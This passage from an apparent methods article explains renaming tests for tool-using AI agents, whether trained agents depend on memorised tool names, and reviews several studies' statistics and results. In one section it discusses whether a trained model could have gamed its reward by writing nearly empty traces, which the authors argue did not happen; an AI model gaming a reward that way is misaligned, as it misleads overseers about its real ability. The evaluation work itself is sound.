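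To prevent this, the researchers replaced descriptive names such as "email" with `resource_1`, `resource_2` and so on. They randomly reassigned these identifiers at the start of each training attempt and kept the assignment fixed until the attempt ended. The email archive might be `resource_3` in one attempt and `resource_1` in the next. Five resources allow 120 such assignments, and the 50 resources in two of the three datasets allow about 3 × 10^64. Across attempts, an identifier gives no information about a resource's topic, so relying on names earns no more reward than guessing. The model has to consult its memory instead, which stores, for each resource, the documents the agent has cited from it.

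To measure the benefit of the anonymous names and the reshuffling, Romero and Karypis also trained the model without them. Their main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recommended resources that were relevant with the share of relevant resources that the model recommended.

| Dataset | Training workplaces per run | F1 without anonymous, reshuffled names | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
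| NFCorpus (medical documents) | 1 | 45.35 | 50.69 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 12 | 68.40 | 67.94 |

Romero and Karypis think this suggests that reshuffling helps most when there are few workplaces to train on, because a model that sees many workplaces already meets enough variety. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The two datasets differ in much more than the number of workplaces, and NFCorpus had only 42 usable test questions in the main comparison. The experiment also removed the anonymous names and the reshuffling together, so it cannot separate their effects.

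Reshuffling is better suited to training than to a renaming test because it reuses the old names, which makes legacy calls look valid. A random permutation also leaves one name unchanged on average, however many there are. With five names, that is a fifth of them. A tester who still wants to reshuffle should exclude the assignments that leave any name unchanged, which reduces the 120 possible assignments to 44.

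### What a sound pool requires

A lower score after renaming is evidence about an agent's training only if the new names are otherwise about as usable as the old ones. Testers can easily prevent most of the problems that make a pool of names fail this condition once they know to look for them.

Two tools must never share an alias, but they can end up with the same one by accident when a program draws each alias separately. Suppose `process_value` were in AgentLTL's lists for both `tool_b` and `tool_c`. A task that uses both tools would give them the same name with a probability of 1/15 × 1/16, or one in 240. Over 39 such tasks, the chance of at least one clash is about 15%, and even a perfect agent would lose points on a task with a clash. The simplest remedy is to make sure no alias appears in more than one tool's list. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also required any two nonsense words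 or random strings to differ by at least three single-character changes, so that one slip could not turn one label into another.

An alias must also be absent from the agent's training. When Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues moved from the door game to real tools, they named the tools `tool_a`, `tool_x`, `tool_k` and so on. The same scheme would not work for an agent trained on AgentLTL, because the tool that adds up a list might be renamed `tool_c`, a name the agent already has strong habits about. A tester can search the training traces for every alias before the test, but nobody can keep a name like `aggregate_metrics` out of all the public code that a model has read. This does less harm, because the model read that code before its training as an agent began.

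Argument names have to fit the tool's new name, so in AgentLTL they depend on the alias as well as on the tool. The list tool takes `batch_seed` when it is called `list_transaction_ids` and `intake_seed` when it is called `enumerate_patients`. Drawing tool and argument names separately could produce `enumerate_patients(package_id)`, and an agent could reasonably hesitate over what to pass to it.

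Renaming must not change an argument's type, and the new name should not suggest a different one. If `x` becomes `patient_name`, the schema may still require a whole number, but the name suggests text. AgentLTL comes close to this problem by replacing `node` with `package_id`. The tool expects a whole number, but software packages usually go by names such as `numpy`. The new name should also show whether the argument is a single value or a list. `tool_d` takes a list, so `readings` is a good replacement for `numbers` and `reading` would be a poor one.

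Old names have to be removed from descriptions and examples as well as from the list of tools. If the description of `accumulate_readings` still says "adds up the results of `tool_b` and `tool_c`", an agent that remembers the old procedure can tell which step this tool belongs to and work out the rest by elimination. Another agent might try to call `tool_b` because the name still appears in the schema. The tool-retrieval study mentioned earlier found that such remnants are common in real documentation, so a tester should search for them with a program and then read a sample.

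The hardest requirement to meet is that old and new names be similar in length and clarity. When they are not, the result can be a zero, as in the door game. AgentLTL's pool also fails this requirement, since `normalize_reading` is nearly three times as long as `tool_c` and far more descriptive. Synonyms come closest to meeting it, but they are scarce. Clarity also tends to conflict with the other requirements. A model handles familiar words easily because it has seen them often, but that familiarity also lets them suggest something false about a tool.

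No alias is perfectly neutral, so it helps to have several for each tool. If each tool has one fixed alias, as in *EO-Gym*, an unlucky choice affects every task that uses the tool, and the tester has no other alias to compare it with. With a pool of aliases like AgentLTL's, the tester can run the same 39 tasks under several independent draws. If the score varies much more between draws than between repeated runs with the same names, part of any drop comes from the particular names rather than the loss of the old ones.

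## Measuring the effect of new names

The simplest measure in a renaming test is the renaming gap, which is the score with the original names minus the score with the new ones. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks with the original names and 60% with the new ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. A negative gap means the agent did better with the new names.

Papers differ in the order of subtraction, and Gu and colleagues use both orders. They subtract the new score from the old one when they describe their method, but report their results as the new score minus the old, so a loss appears as a negative number. The "gap" can also include the effects of changes other than new names. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, subtract in the order used here, but their altered tests also include typing errors in the request and extra tools that compete with the right one.

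### The untrained model as a control

A gap of 20 points does not by itself show that an agent relied on the old names. The new names may be harder for every model, as the random strings were in the door game, or they may be easier. When Gu and colleagues renamed the tools in six environments, GPT-3.5, an older model that served as an untrained control, scored higher on average with the new names in five of them. In one, where the task is to look up facts in a large database, its score rose from 35.3 to more than 46 with either set of new names.

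Testers can allow for this by giving the same test to the model as it was before training. The difference in gaps is the renaming gap of the trained model minus that of the untrained one. In this invented example it is 15 points:

| | Old names | New names | Renaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| After training | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Gain from training | 40 points | 25 points | 15 points |

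Subtracting down the last column or across the last row gives the same 15 in the corner. The difference in gaps is therefore the part of the gain from training that is lost when the names change. Here training added 40 points with the old names and 25 with the new ones.

The control matters just as much when the new names are easier. Suppose the untrained model had scored 40% with the old names and 50% with the new ones, while the trained agent scored 80% with both. The trained agent's gap would be zero, but training would have added 40 points with the old names and only 30 with the new ones.

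The control should be the model the agent was trained from, before that training. Gu and colleagues could use this control on one of their two benchmarks, where they fine-tuned four models themselves. On the other, they tested agents that other researchers had released and used GPT models for comparison. Results from the GPT models show whether the new names are hard in general, but not whether they are hard for the model an agent was made from.

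Tajdini and colleagues report enough scores to calculate the measure for two small models they trained by reinforcement learning. The new names were neutral, such as `function_01`.

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training | Difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.7 − 61.5 = 2.2 | 73.3 − 70.7 = 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.2 − 82.0 = 2.2 | 84.8 − 84.6 = 0.2 | −2.0 |

Each score has a margin of error of up to 2 points, so neither difference is clearly distinct from zero. The test tools also came from a separate benchmark, so the models had probably learned few associations with those tools' names in training.

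### Scores near zero

A renaming gap can't be larger than the score with the old names. A model that solves 2% of its tasks has a gap of at most 2 points, even if it fails every task with the new names. AgentFLAN, one of the trained agents that Gu and colleagues tested, scored 0 in the simulated household with the old names, so its score could not fall when the names changed. It scored 5 with synonyms and 0 with symbols.

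An untrained model that scores near zero is useless as a control. The gap between its scores with the original and new names will be close to zero whether the new names are easy or hard, so subtracting it leaves the trained agent's gap almost unchanged. This problem is common because developers often train agents on tasks that the untrained model can hardly do.

Percentage points can also mislead at higher scores. If an untrained model falls from 40% to 30% and the trained one from 80% to 60%, the trained model's drop is 10 points larger, although each model has lost a quarter of its successes. It therefore helps to report the proportional loss as well. Better still, testers can pick tasks that the untrained model solves about half the time, or use a score that gives partial credit, such as the compliance score.

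### Counting calls to old names

The legacy-call count is the average number of calls to old names per task. For most of the untrained models that Gu and colleagues tested, it is zero or near zero in nearly every environment. The main exception is an environment where the agent writes database queries in a code block labelled `sql`, which the renaming changes to `query`. The untrained Gemma3-4B still used the old label 6.9 times per task, presumably because it had seen many blocks labelled `sql` in the ordinary text of its general training. Legacy-call counts, like scores, therefore need to be compared with those of an untrained model.

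The average also depends on how an agent reacts to errors. An agent that uses an old name once, reads the error message and switches adds 1 to the total, whereas one that repeats the old name until it runs out of steps might add 20. The share of tasks with at least one legacy call shows how common the habit is without being inflated by these repeats. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* measures persistence with the score e^−(n−1), where n is the number of invalid attempts. One attempt scores 1, two score about 0.37 and three about 0.14.

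An agent that makes no legacy calls can still choose the wrong name every time, even if it copies the new names correctly from the schemas.

### Offering both names at once

Gu and colleagues also measure which name an agent prefers, in the environments that accept both old names and synonyms. If the agent makes o calls by old names and n calls by new names in a task, the ratio for that task is (o + 1)/(n + 1). Interface Reliance, or IR, is the geometric mean of these ratios over all K tasks:

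IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ ln((o + 1)/(n + 1))]

If the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, the agent has no overall preference, and a higher value means it prefers the old names. Suppose an agent makes nine calls by old names and none by new ones in one task, and one call of each kind in another. Adding one to each count gives ratios of 10/1 = 10 and 2/2 = 1. Their geometric mean is √10, or about 3.2, while their ordinary average is 5.5.

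The geometric mean works better than the ordinary average here because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first. An agent might make nine calls by old names in one task and nine by new names in the next, giving ratios of 10 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 1, which is right for an agent with no overall preference, while their ordinary average is about 5.

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero but makes the ratio depend on the length of the task. An agent that always uses old names gets a ratio of 2 in a task with one call and 21 in a task with twenty. The ratio also depends on the constant, since adding 0.5 instead of 1 would raise the 3.2 in the example to 4.4, and adding 2 would lower it to 2.3. I would compare values between models on the same tasks, but not between an environment with short tasks and one with long tasks.

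A model may also favour whichever name it reads first, so Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with the old names first and once with the new names first. They describe two ways of combining the runs, which can give different results. If a task gives counts of 9 and 0 in one order and 1 and 1 in the other, averaging the counts first gives 6/1.5 = 4, while averaging the logarithms gives 3.2 again.

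Interface Reliance measures an agent's preference for the old names, which can differ from its ability to work without them. An agent may choose the old names whenever they are available and still manage well without them. An agent may also show little preference but fail when the old names are removed. AgentLM-70B, an agent trained by imitation, had a value of 0.93 in the simulated shop, yet its score there fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when only the synonyms were valid. The formula may partly explain this, because a task in which the agent makes no valid calls has a ratio of 1/1, the same as a task in which it uses both names equally.

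### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

A tester who runs the same tasks under both sets of names can compare the outcomes task by task. Here is an invented result for 100 tasks:

| | Solved with new names | Failed with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with old names | 45 | 15 |
| Failed with old names | 5 | 35 |

The score falls from 60% to 50%. If the two scores are treated as unpaired samples, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time. McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies to models that developers have altered to make them cheaper to run, uses only the 20 tasks whose outcome changed. Of these, 15 went from success to failure. If the new names had no effect, 15 or more of the 20 would change in that direction about 2% of the time, so the paired test gives fairly good evidence of a real fall.

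Pairing also reduces the number of tasks a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, separate samples require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

tasks per condition. In a paired test, the share of tasks that change outcome minus the square of the gap replaces the middle term. With the figures in the table that is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 instead of 0.49, and about 150 tasks are enough. Elkoussy and Perez have 39 tasks with new names and 83 others with the training names, which would detect such a fall only about 18% of the time. A difference in gaps is harder still to detect, because four scores contribute noise. The invented difference of 15 points would take about 300 tasks per condition with separate samples.

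Pairing outcomes across conditions requires only careful record-keeping. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work over to tools, had 5,000 individual outcomes per condition but had not linked them across conditions, so its comparison had to use the averages of three runs.

Running each task twice with the old names shows how many outcomes change by chance, and averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be distinguishable with separate samples and one run per problem. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

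Repeating runs with the same aliases doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of aliases. Suppose the true gap varies between draws from the alias pool with a standard deviation of 6 points. A test that uses one draw throughout will typically be off by about that much, however many tasks it includes, while averaging nine draws reduces the error to 2 points. The trained and untrained models should get the same draws. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a statistical model that separates the differences between language models from the variation between questions, and a tester could add the draw as another source of variation.

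### When the fall is not significant

Suppose a test finds a fall of 4 points that is not statistically significant. A small test could easily give that result when the real fall is 10 points, so it is not evidence that the agent is unaffected. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review that found the same mistake in medical research. Of 88 reports on whether treatments were equivalent, 59 claimed equivalence because a test found no significant difference.

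To support a claim of invariance, a tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and has to set it before running the test. As *Through the looking glass* explains for drug trials, researchers usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, four invented results would read as follows:

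| Renaming gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | Invariant within the margin |
| 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | A real fall, but within the margin |
| 4 | −3 to 11 | Undecided |
| 12 | 7 to 17 | A fall larger than the margin |

A difference can be detectable and still fall within the margin, as in the second row. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found a detectable difference between the languages for four of twelve models, but none was above 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. It compared the languages only for models that scored clearly above the bottom of the scale. The same precaution makes sense in renaming tests, because a model that fails every task under both sets of names would be counted as invariant.

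A wide margin makes the claim easy to support but almost uninformative. In drug trials, according to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the lowest plausible benefit of the standard drug over a placebo. Here, the corresponding benefit is the agent's gain from training. If training raised the agent's score by only 6 points, a margin of 5 could support the claim even if renaming erased most of that gain.

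If 20% of outcomes change between the two sets of names and the true gap is zero, a paired test needs about 690 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points in either direction. Halving that margin quadruples the number of tasks. If the true gap is 2 points instead of zero, the test needs about 1,370 tasks for the 5-point margin. For the zero-gap case, the planning formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives only 495 tasks, which actually provide about a 60% chance of success. Its result is too low because it allows for the interval crossing only one end of the margin, when the interval could cross either.

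An unchanged score also does not mean that behaviour is unchanged, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found 145 cases in which the two had exactly the same score. In 128 of them, the two models had answered different sets of questions correctly.

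## A model trained on generic names and tested on unseen ones

Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model on AgentLTL's arithmetic tools, named `tool_a` to `tool_d`, and then tested it on tasks that used unseen names from their alias pool. Its accuracy with the unseen names rose from 23.1% before training to 61.5% after, which they took as a sign that it had learned procedures rather than names. The results are consistent with that interpretation, but also with others.

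### Training on four tools

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, using Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The model made 16 attempts at each of 300 tasks, for a total of 4,800. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The run took about 317 hours on a single Nvidia DGX Spark.

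The tasks came from 15 templates, with 20 tasks each. Tasks from the same template follow the same procedure but start with different numbers. In the shortest template, the model calls `tool_a`, then either `tool_b` or `tool_c` depending on the result, and finally `tool_c`. In one of the longest, it computes two starting values, calls `tool_b` twice for each, and adds up the four results with `tool_d`. The prompt spells out the procedure in short sentences, so the model only has to carry it out.

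The reward gave a weight of 0.5 to compliance, 0.25 to the answer and 0.25 to closeness to the reference trace. A wrong answer in the right format received a tenth of the answer score. An attempt with a perfect trace and a wrong final number therefore scored 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.775, so the model could get most of the reward before it got any answers right.

Elkoussy and Perez took two precautions against the model memorising call sequences. They added an extra call to `tool_a` at the start, the end, or both ends of many tasks, and had the model add its result to the answer. In four of the templates, they also let either `tool_a` or `tool_c` compute the starting values. Neither precaution changed any names, so the model could still learn a shortcut based on them.

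All three parts of the reward rose on the tasks used to monitor training. Compliance went from 0.511 to 0.770, the answer score from 0.296 to 0.728, and closeness from 0.301 to 0.782. Elkoussy and Perez argue that the model was therefore not gaming the reward by writing nearly empty traces, which break few rules but would have scored badly on the answer and closeness.

### Four tests and a benchmark

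They then used four sets of new tasks to compare the model before and after training. The first used the 15 training templates with new numbers. The second did the same but included the extra calls to `tool_a`. The third used two patterns they had kept out of training: a loop that runs until a total reaches a target, and a series of branching decisions. The fourth kept the trained patterns but replaced the tool and argument names with aliases.

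They also ran both versions of the model on AgentLTL's full benchmark, which has longer prompts, eight tools instead of four, and tasks that need up to 50 calls. The benchmark's 360 runs probably include repeats, since twelve templates, five difficulty levels and two random seeds allow only 120 different tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
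|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, trained names | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| The same with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Unseen patterns, trained names | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained patterns, unseen names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

Training clearly helped. On the full benchmark, the trained model slightly outscored two far larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (55.6%) and Gemma-4-31B (50.8%). But Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as the trained model, solved 98.9% without any training on these tools.

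Part of the gain on the benchmark came from stopping in time. The untrained model averaged 50.5 calls per task, often cycling through the tools without making progress, while the trained model averaged 9.1. On the four smaller tests the number of calls hardly changed, so the gains there must have come from better calls or better use of their results.

The case for procedural learning rests largely on the third and fourth tests. In each, the trained model solved 15 more of the 39 tasks than the untrained one, a gain of 38.5 percentage points. Elkoussy and Perez call this "consistent with the reward inducing structural rather than surface skill". Their summary slightly overstates the results with aliases. They write that accuracy more than tripled on all four tests, but with aliases it rose by a factor of 2.7. The 17.5-point compliance gain in their abstract comes from the test with unseen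 patterns, and the gain with aliases was 12.5 points.

They trained only one small model and are cautious about how far the result extends, calling the model's performance on unseen patterns and tools suggestive. Larger models may recall more from memory and be harder to steer away from a shortcut. The tools are also artificial. They always return the same integer for the same input and never fail, whereas real tools can return incomplete or inconsistent results.

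### The gap before and after training

The trained model solved 67.5% of the 83 tasks with trained names and 61.5% of the 39 tasks with aliases, a renaming gap of about 6 points. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −12 to 24 points, so the new names could have lowered the model's accuracy by about a third or raised it.

That interval comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that such formulas make intervals too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian method they recommend gives almost the same range here, so the formula is not the main problem.

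A bigger problem is that the formula treats every task as independent, although tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Across the four smaller tests, the trained model solved all 26 tasks from two templates and only 4 of the 46 tasks from four others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for groups of related questions, and on one reading test the correction tripled the standard error. The true uncertainty about the 6-point gap is therefore probably larger than 18 points.

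Comparison with the untrained model weakens the case for the paper's conclusion. The untrained model solved 4.8% of the tasks with generic names and 23.1% with aliases, a renaming gap of −18 points. The trained model's gap was about 24 points higher, because training added 63 points under the generic names it used and 38 under the aliases, which the model had never seen. The compliance score also rose more under the trained names (0.286) than under the aliases (0.125).

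If the four scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in gaps is about 1 to 47 points, which barely excludes zero. Accounting for the templates could easily make the interval include zero.

### Other reasons for the smaller gain

A name shortcut would make the gain smaller under new names, but so would several other things. The simplest explanation is that the two tests contain different tasks, so the numbers and possibly the mix of templates changed along with the names.

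The mix of templates matters because the untrained model's few successes were concentrated in three of them. On the trained patterns, it solved 25 of 222 tasks. The three templates supplied 51 of those tasks and 18 of the successes, so the model solved about 35% of their tasks and 4% of the rest. If the test with aliases drew heavily on these templates, the untrained model would score higher with aliases for reasons unrelated to names. Elkoussy and Perez give scores by template only for all four tests combined, so readers cannot check the mix directly, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At those rates, the three templates would have to supply about 60% of the tasks with aliases to produce a score of 23.1%, and they make up 23% of the tasks overall.

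The result also depends heavily on which test with trained names serves as the comparison. The 24 points come from the plain version. The version with extra calls used the same names and the same templates, and its results were quite different:

| Tasks with trained names | Gap before training | Gap after training | Difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (83) | −18.3 | 5.9 | 24.2 |
| With extra calls (100) | −11.1 | −15.5 | −4.5 |
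| Both together (183) | −14.3 | −5.8 | 8.5 |

(These figures come from the numbers of tasks solved, so some differ by 0.1 from what the rounded percentages give.)

The tasks with aliases gained slightly more from training than the tasks with extra calls. Combining the two tests with trained names leaves a difference of about 9 points, well within the noise. It is unclear which comparison is right, because the description of the test with aliases leaves unclear whether any of its tasks had extra calls.

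In the second row, the trained model scored 21 points lower on tasks with an extra call to `tool_a` than on plain ones (with an interval of about 14 points either way), even though it had practised such calls in training. Its score was only 6 points lower when every tool had a new name. If the model had mainly memorised names, the new names would probably have gone with the larger drop. But these are again different tasks, and an extra call makes a task harder for any agent by adding a number to keep track of until the end.

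The tools may also have differed between the tasks with aliases and the training tasks. The hospital example described earlier begins with `enumerate_patients`, which returns the whole list, whereas the training version of that template fetched items one at a time with `tool_a`. If the tasks with aliases generally used the list tool, some of them needed fewer calls than their training counterparts, which would help explain the untrained model's better score.

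Even if the tasks were identical, the aliases would not be a neutral replacement for uninformative names like `tool_a`, because many of them hint at what a tool does. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) uses this effect deliberately, renaming tools to match what a small model learned from general text. The new names improved the models' performance, and people generally found them clearer too. For example, `Figlet` became `ascii_converter`.

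Argument names alone can affect which tool a model chooses. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered five models two email tools that did the same job, one with an argument called `to` and the other with `recipient_id`. Without argument descriptions, the models chose the tool with `to` in 90% to 99% of trials. The preference disappeared when both arguments had the same description. Changing `body` to `message` made little difference even without descriptions. AgentLTL's aliases include arguments such as `primary_id`, which stands for a plain number, so some of its new names might mislead a model while others help it.

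If the meaningful names did help the untrained model, training under generic names could have made up for their lack of meaning in two ways. The model may have learned what `tool_d` does, so that it no longer needs the description, or it may have become better at looking up what an uninformative name refers to. Either would raise the score more under generic names than under aliases, because the aliases needed less explanation before training. Only the first is knowledge tied to particular names, and even then the model would be choosing `tool_d` for what it does, which is not quite a name shortcut.

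The untrained model's head start also left less room for improvement. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain from training by the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. With the trained names, training closed 66% of that gap on the plain tasks and 39% on the tasks with extra calls. With aliases, it closed 50%.

A fairly small experiment would remove much of this uncertainty. AgentLTL's generator always produces the same task from the same template, difficulty and seed, so a tester could rerun the 39 aliased tasks under their original names. With two models, that would take 78 runs. A third version with new, meaningless names, such as single letters that training never used, would separate the effect of losing familiar names from the benefit of meaningful ones. Elkoussy and Perez have released the tasks, scripts and trained weights. Thirty-nine pairs would still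 leave a wide interval, but the generator can easily make more tasks.

### Tools that training never used

Half of the tools in the full benchmark were absent from training. Elkoussy and Perez sort the benchmark's twelve templates by how closely each resembles the training tasks. On four templates that training had covered in a shorter form, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 73.3%. On seven that combine familiar elements in new ways, it rose from 4.2% to 49.5%.

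The remaining template, `dynamic_expansion`, has no counterpart in training, and neither of its tools appeared in any training task. The agent explores a network from a starting point, using `tool_expand` to list the points that branch off and `tool_value` to get a number for each, and adds up the high values. Accuracy still rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, which should be 4 and 14 runs out of 30. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence of a skill that transfers.

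The result rules out an agent that can only call the four names it was trained on. A model that had only learned to write `tool_a` first would have started every one of these tasks with a mistake. But the tools' behaviour is new as well as their names, so this is not a renaming test, and we can't tell how the model would have done on the same template with familiar names. The new names are also easier than most aliases, because they share the prefix `tool_` with the trained ones, and "expand" and "value" describe the tools fairly well.

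The compliance score on this template rose less than accuracy, from 0.606 to 0.724. The trained model made 4.9 calls per run, down from 10.5. Even the easiest version, two levels deep with one branch at each point, takes about four calls, and harder ones have up to six levels and three branches at each point. Some correct answers may therefore have come from searches that ended early, or the model may have solved mainly the short tasks. If the 30 runs are three attempts at each of ten tasks, they are weaker evidence than 30 separate tasks would be.

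### A procedure that training made worse

The average gains hide large differences between templates. These are some of the results from the four smaller tests combined:

| Template | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls with one branch | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0.373 | 0.987 |
| Two branches, then a merge | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.707 | 0.971 |
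| Six calls with two branches | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| Filter a list, then process it | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| Nested loop, two by two | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.560 |

The nested-loop template makes four calls to `tool_b` and adds up the results. Accuracy on it fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, even though it was one of the 15 templates in training. Seven tasks are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely, but compliance also fell sharply.

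Elkoussy and Perez explain the fall by saying that the untrained model wrote very short traces that happened to satisfy a permissive set of rules without running the inner loop, while the trained model attempted the full loop and failed. This is hard to reconcile with their own scores. Leaving out one of the four calls to `tool_b` would break the rules for the whole sequence and for the number of calls, which have a combined weight of 7, so the untrained model is unlikely to have done this often with a compliance score of 0.956. The answer also had to match exactly, and it is a sum of four numbers that each depend on a separate call. It seems more likely that the untrained model could usually carry out this procedure and the trained one usually could not.

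A name shortcut alone does not explain such a fall, since most of the tasks in the combined results used the trained names. Habits learned from the other templates might explain it. Many of those templates follow a call to `tool_b` with a branch or another processing step, and a model that had learned to expect one could make mistakes on a task that is plain repetition. The traces would show whether this happened. On the full benchmark, the score on the template that combines nested loops with branching stayed at zero after training, so whatever the model learned about procedures did not extend to nested loops under any names.

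## Agents trained to imitate demonstrations

Elkoussy and Perez's model learned from its own attempts. Gu and colleagues tested agents trained by imitation in 16 environments and found that some agents lost nearly their whole score when the names changed, while others lost almost none of it.

### Sixteen environments and two sets of aliases

Six of the environments come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks that include simulated households, online shopping, databases and word games. Gu and colleagues replaced the action names in each, first with synonyms and then with the symbols `z1`, `z2` and so on, but left the descriptions unchanged. Several reviewers checked that each synonym meant the same as the old name and did not make the action easier or harder to use.

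The renaming differs between the two collections. In AgentGym's version of the ALFWorld household tasks, it covers 13 commands, so `go to` becomes `navigate to`. In AgentBench's version, the household commands keep their names, and only the two labels that introduce parts of the agent's output change, from `THOUGHT` to `THINK` and from `ACTION` to `MOVE`. The AgentBench renaming therefore tests a formatting habit more than how an agent chooses tools.

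Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, two from the Gemma3 family and two from Qwen3, with a single pass through the demonstrations, and tested them on AgentGym. On AgentBench they tested existing agents, including AgentLM, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) made from Meta's Llama 2 in *AgentTuning*. AgentLM's training data included 1,866 demonstrations, 351 of them from the simulated shop. GPT-4 produced most of the 1,866. Zeng and colleagues kept a shop demonstration only if it earned full marks, and they mixed one part demonstrations with four parts ordinary conversations.

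### A collapse in the simulated shop

The shop, WebShop, has just two actions, `search` and `click`, and its score measures how well the purchase fits the customer's request. In AgentBench's version, AgentLM-13B scored 61.2 with the names from training, 4.4 with the synonyms `query` and `select`, and 3.1 with symbols. (Gu and colleagues' results list it as a 14-billion-parameter model, but AgentLM comes only in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion.)

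Zeng and colleagues had argued that their training brought out abilities Llama 2 already had and did not make it overfit. They pointed out that AgentLM made far fewer basic mistakes than Llama 2, such as badly formatted answers, and improved on tasks outside its training. Those gains may well be real, but AgentLM mostly could not write `select` where it used to write `click`, which an agent that understands how to shop should be able to do.

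The result with symbols is harder to interpret than the one with synonyms. GPT-5-mini, a capable model used as a control without this training, scored 34.2 in the same shop with synonyms but only 1.25 with symbols, so AgentLM's score of 3.1 can't be due to the training alone. Meaningless names alone don't seem to be the cause either, because the same symbols did little harm in AgentGym's version of the shop.

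Tajdini and colleagues later tested the smallest AgentLM, which has 7 billion parameters, using an adapter much like Gu and colleagues' renaming layer. The model's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`, but it was 75.7 with meaningless names. In both studies, synonyms sharply lowered AgentLM's shopping score, but the results for meaningless names conflict. Tajdini and colleagues' adapter also replaces names in earlier turns, so the agent would see the new names in use, which might help. If the adapter also accepted calls that used the old names, the 75.7 would show very little about whether the agent can use the new ones.

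Tajdini and colleagues then trained a copy of the agent to make the same choices as the original when the actions had neutral names, and to stay consistent when those names changed. The copy scored 76.0 with `find` and `press`, although its training had used neither word. Evidently the original agent already had most of the skills it needed to shop under other names, and it had failed earlier because of how it handled the names. Both versions scored zero when the names suggested the opposite action.

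### How much of the gain survives

The results from AgentGym are less dramatic and easier to interpret, since each model has its own control. These are Qwen3-8B's scores in six of the ten environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Before training: original, synonyms, symbols | After training: original, synonyms, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 200 | 60.1, 55.3, 50.8 | 86.2, 67.1, 59.5 |
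| WebShop | 200 | 10.8, 13.3, 14.6 | 86.4, 80.4, 84.7 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 100 | 70, 60, 63 | 72, 61, 74 |
| SQLGym (database queries) | 200 | 14.5, 11.5, 2.5 | 12, 12.5, 8.5 |
| Weather (weather questions) | 20 | 65, 65, 60 | 40, 45, 40 |
| Wordle (word guessing) | 25 | 88, 88, 96 | 20, 12, 4 |

In SciWorld, training added 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. The difference in gaps is therefore about 14 points for synonyms and 17 for symbols. More than half of the gain depended on the original names, but the trained model still did better than the untrained one under every set of names. The other three models show a similar pattern. Averaged over all four, training added 33 points with the original names, 15 with synonyms and 11 with symbols.

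The shop results are almost the opposite of AgentLM's. Qwen3-8B kept about 90% of its large gain under both renamings. The smallest model, Gemma3-4B, lost more, falling from 85.8 to 50.6 with synonyms, which is still far from a collapse.

Renaming made little difference in the other four environments compared with SciWorld. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents recover more easily when there are few actions to choose from, and that the structure of a task such as writing a database query guides them whatever the names are. A simpler reason to be careful with these results is that training gave Qwen3-8B almost no gain in TextCraft and made it worse in the other three, cutting its Wordle score from 88 to 20, so renaming had little or no gain to remove. Weather and Wordle also have so few tasks that each one is worth 4 or 5 points.

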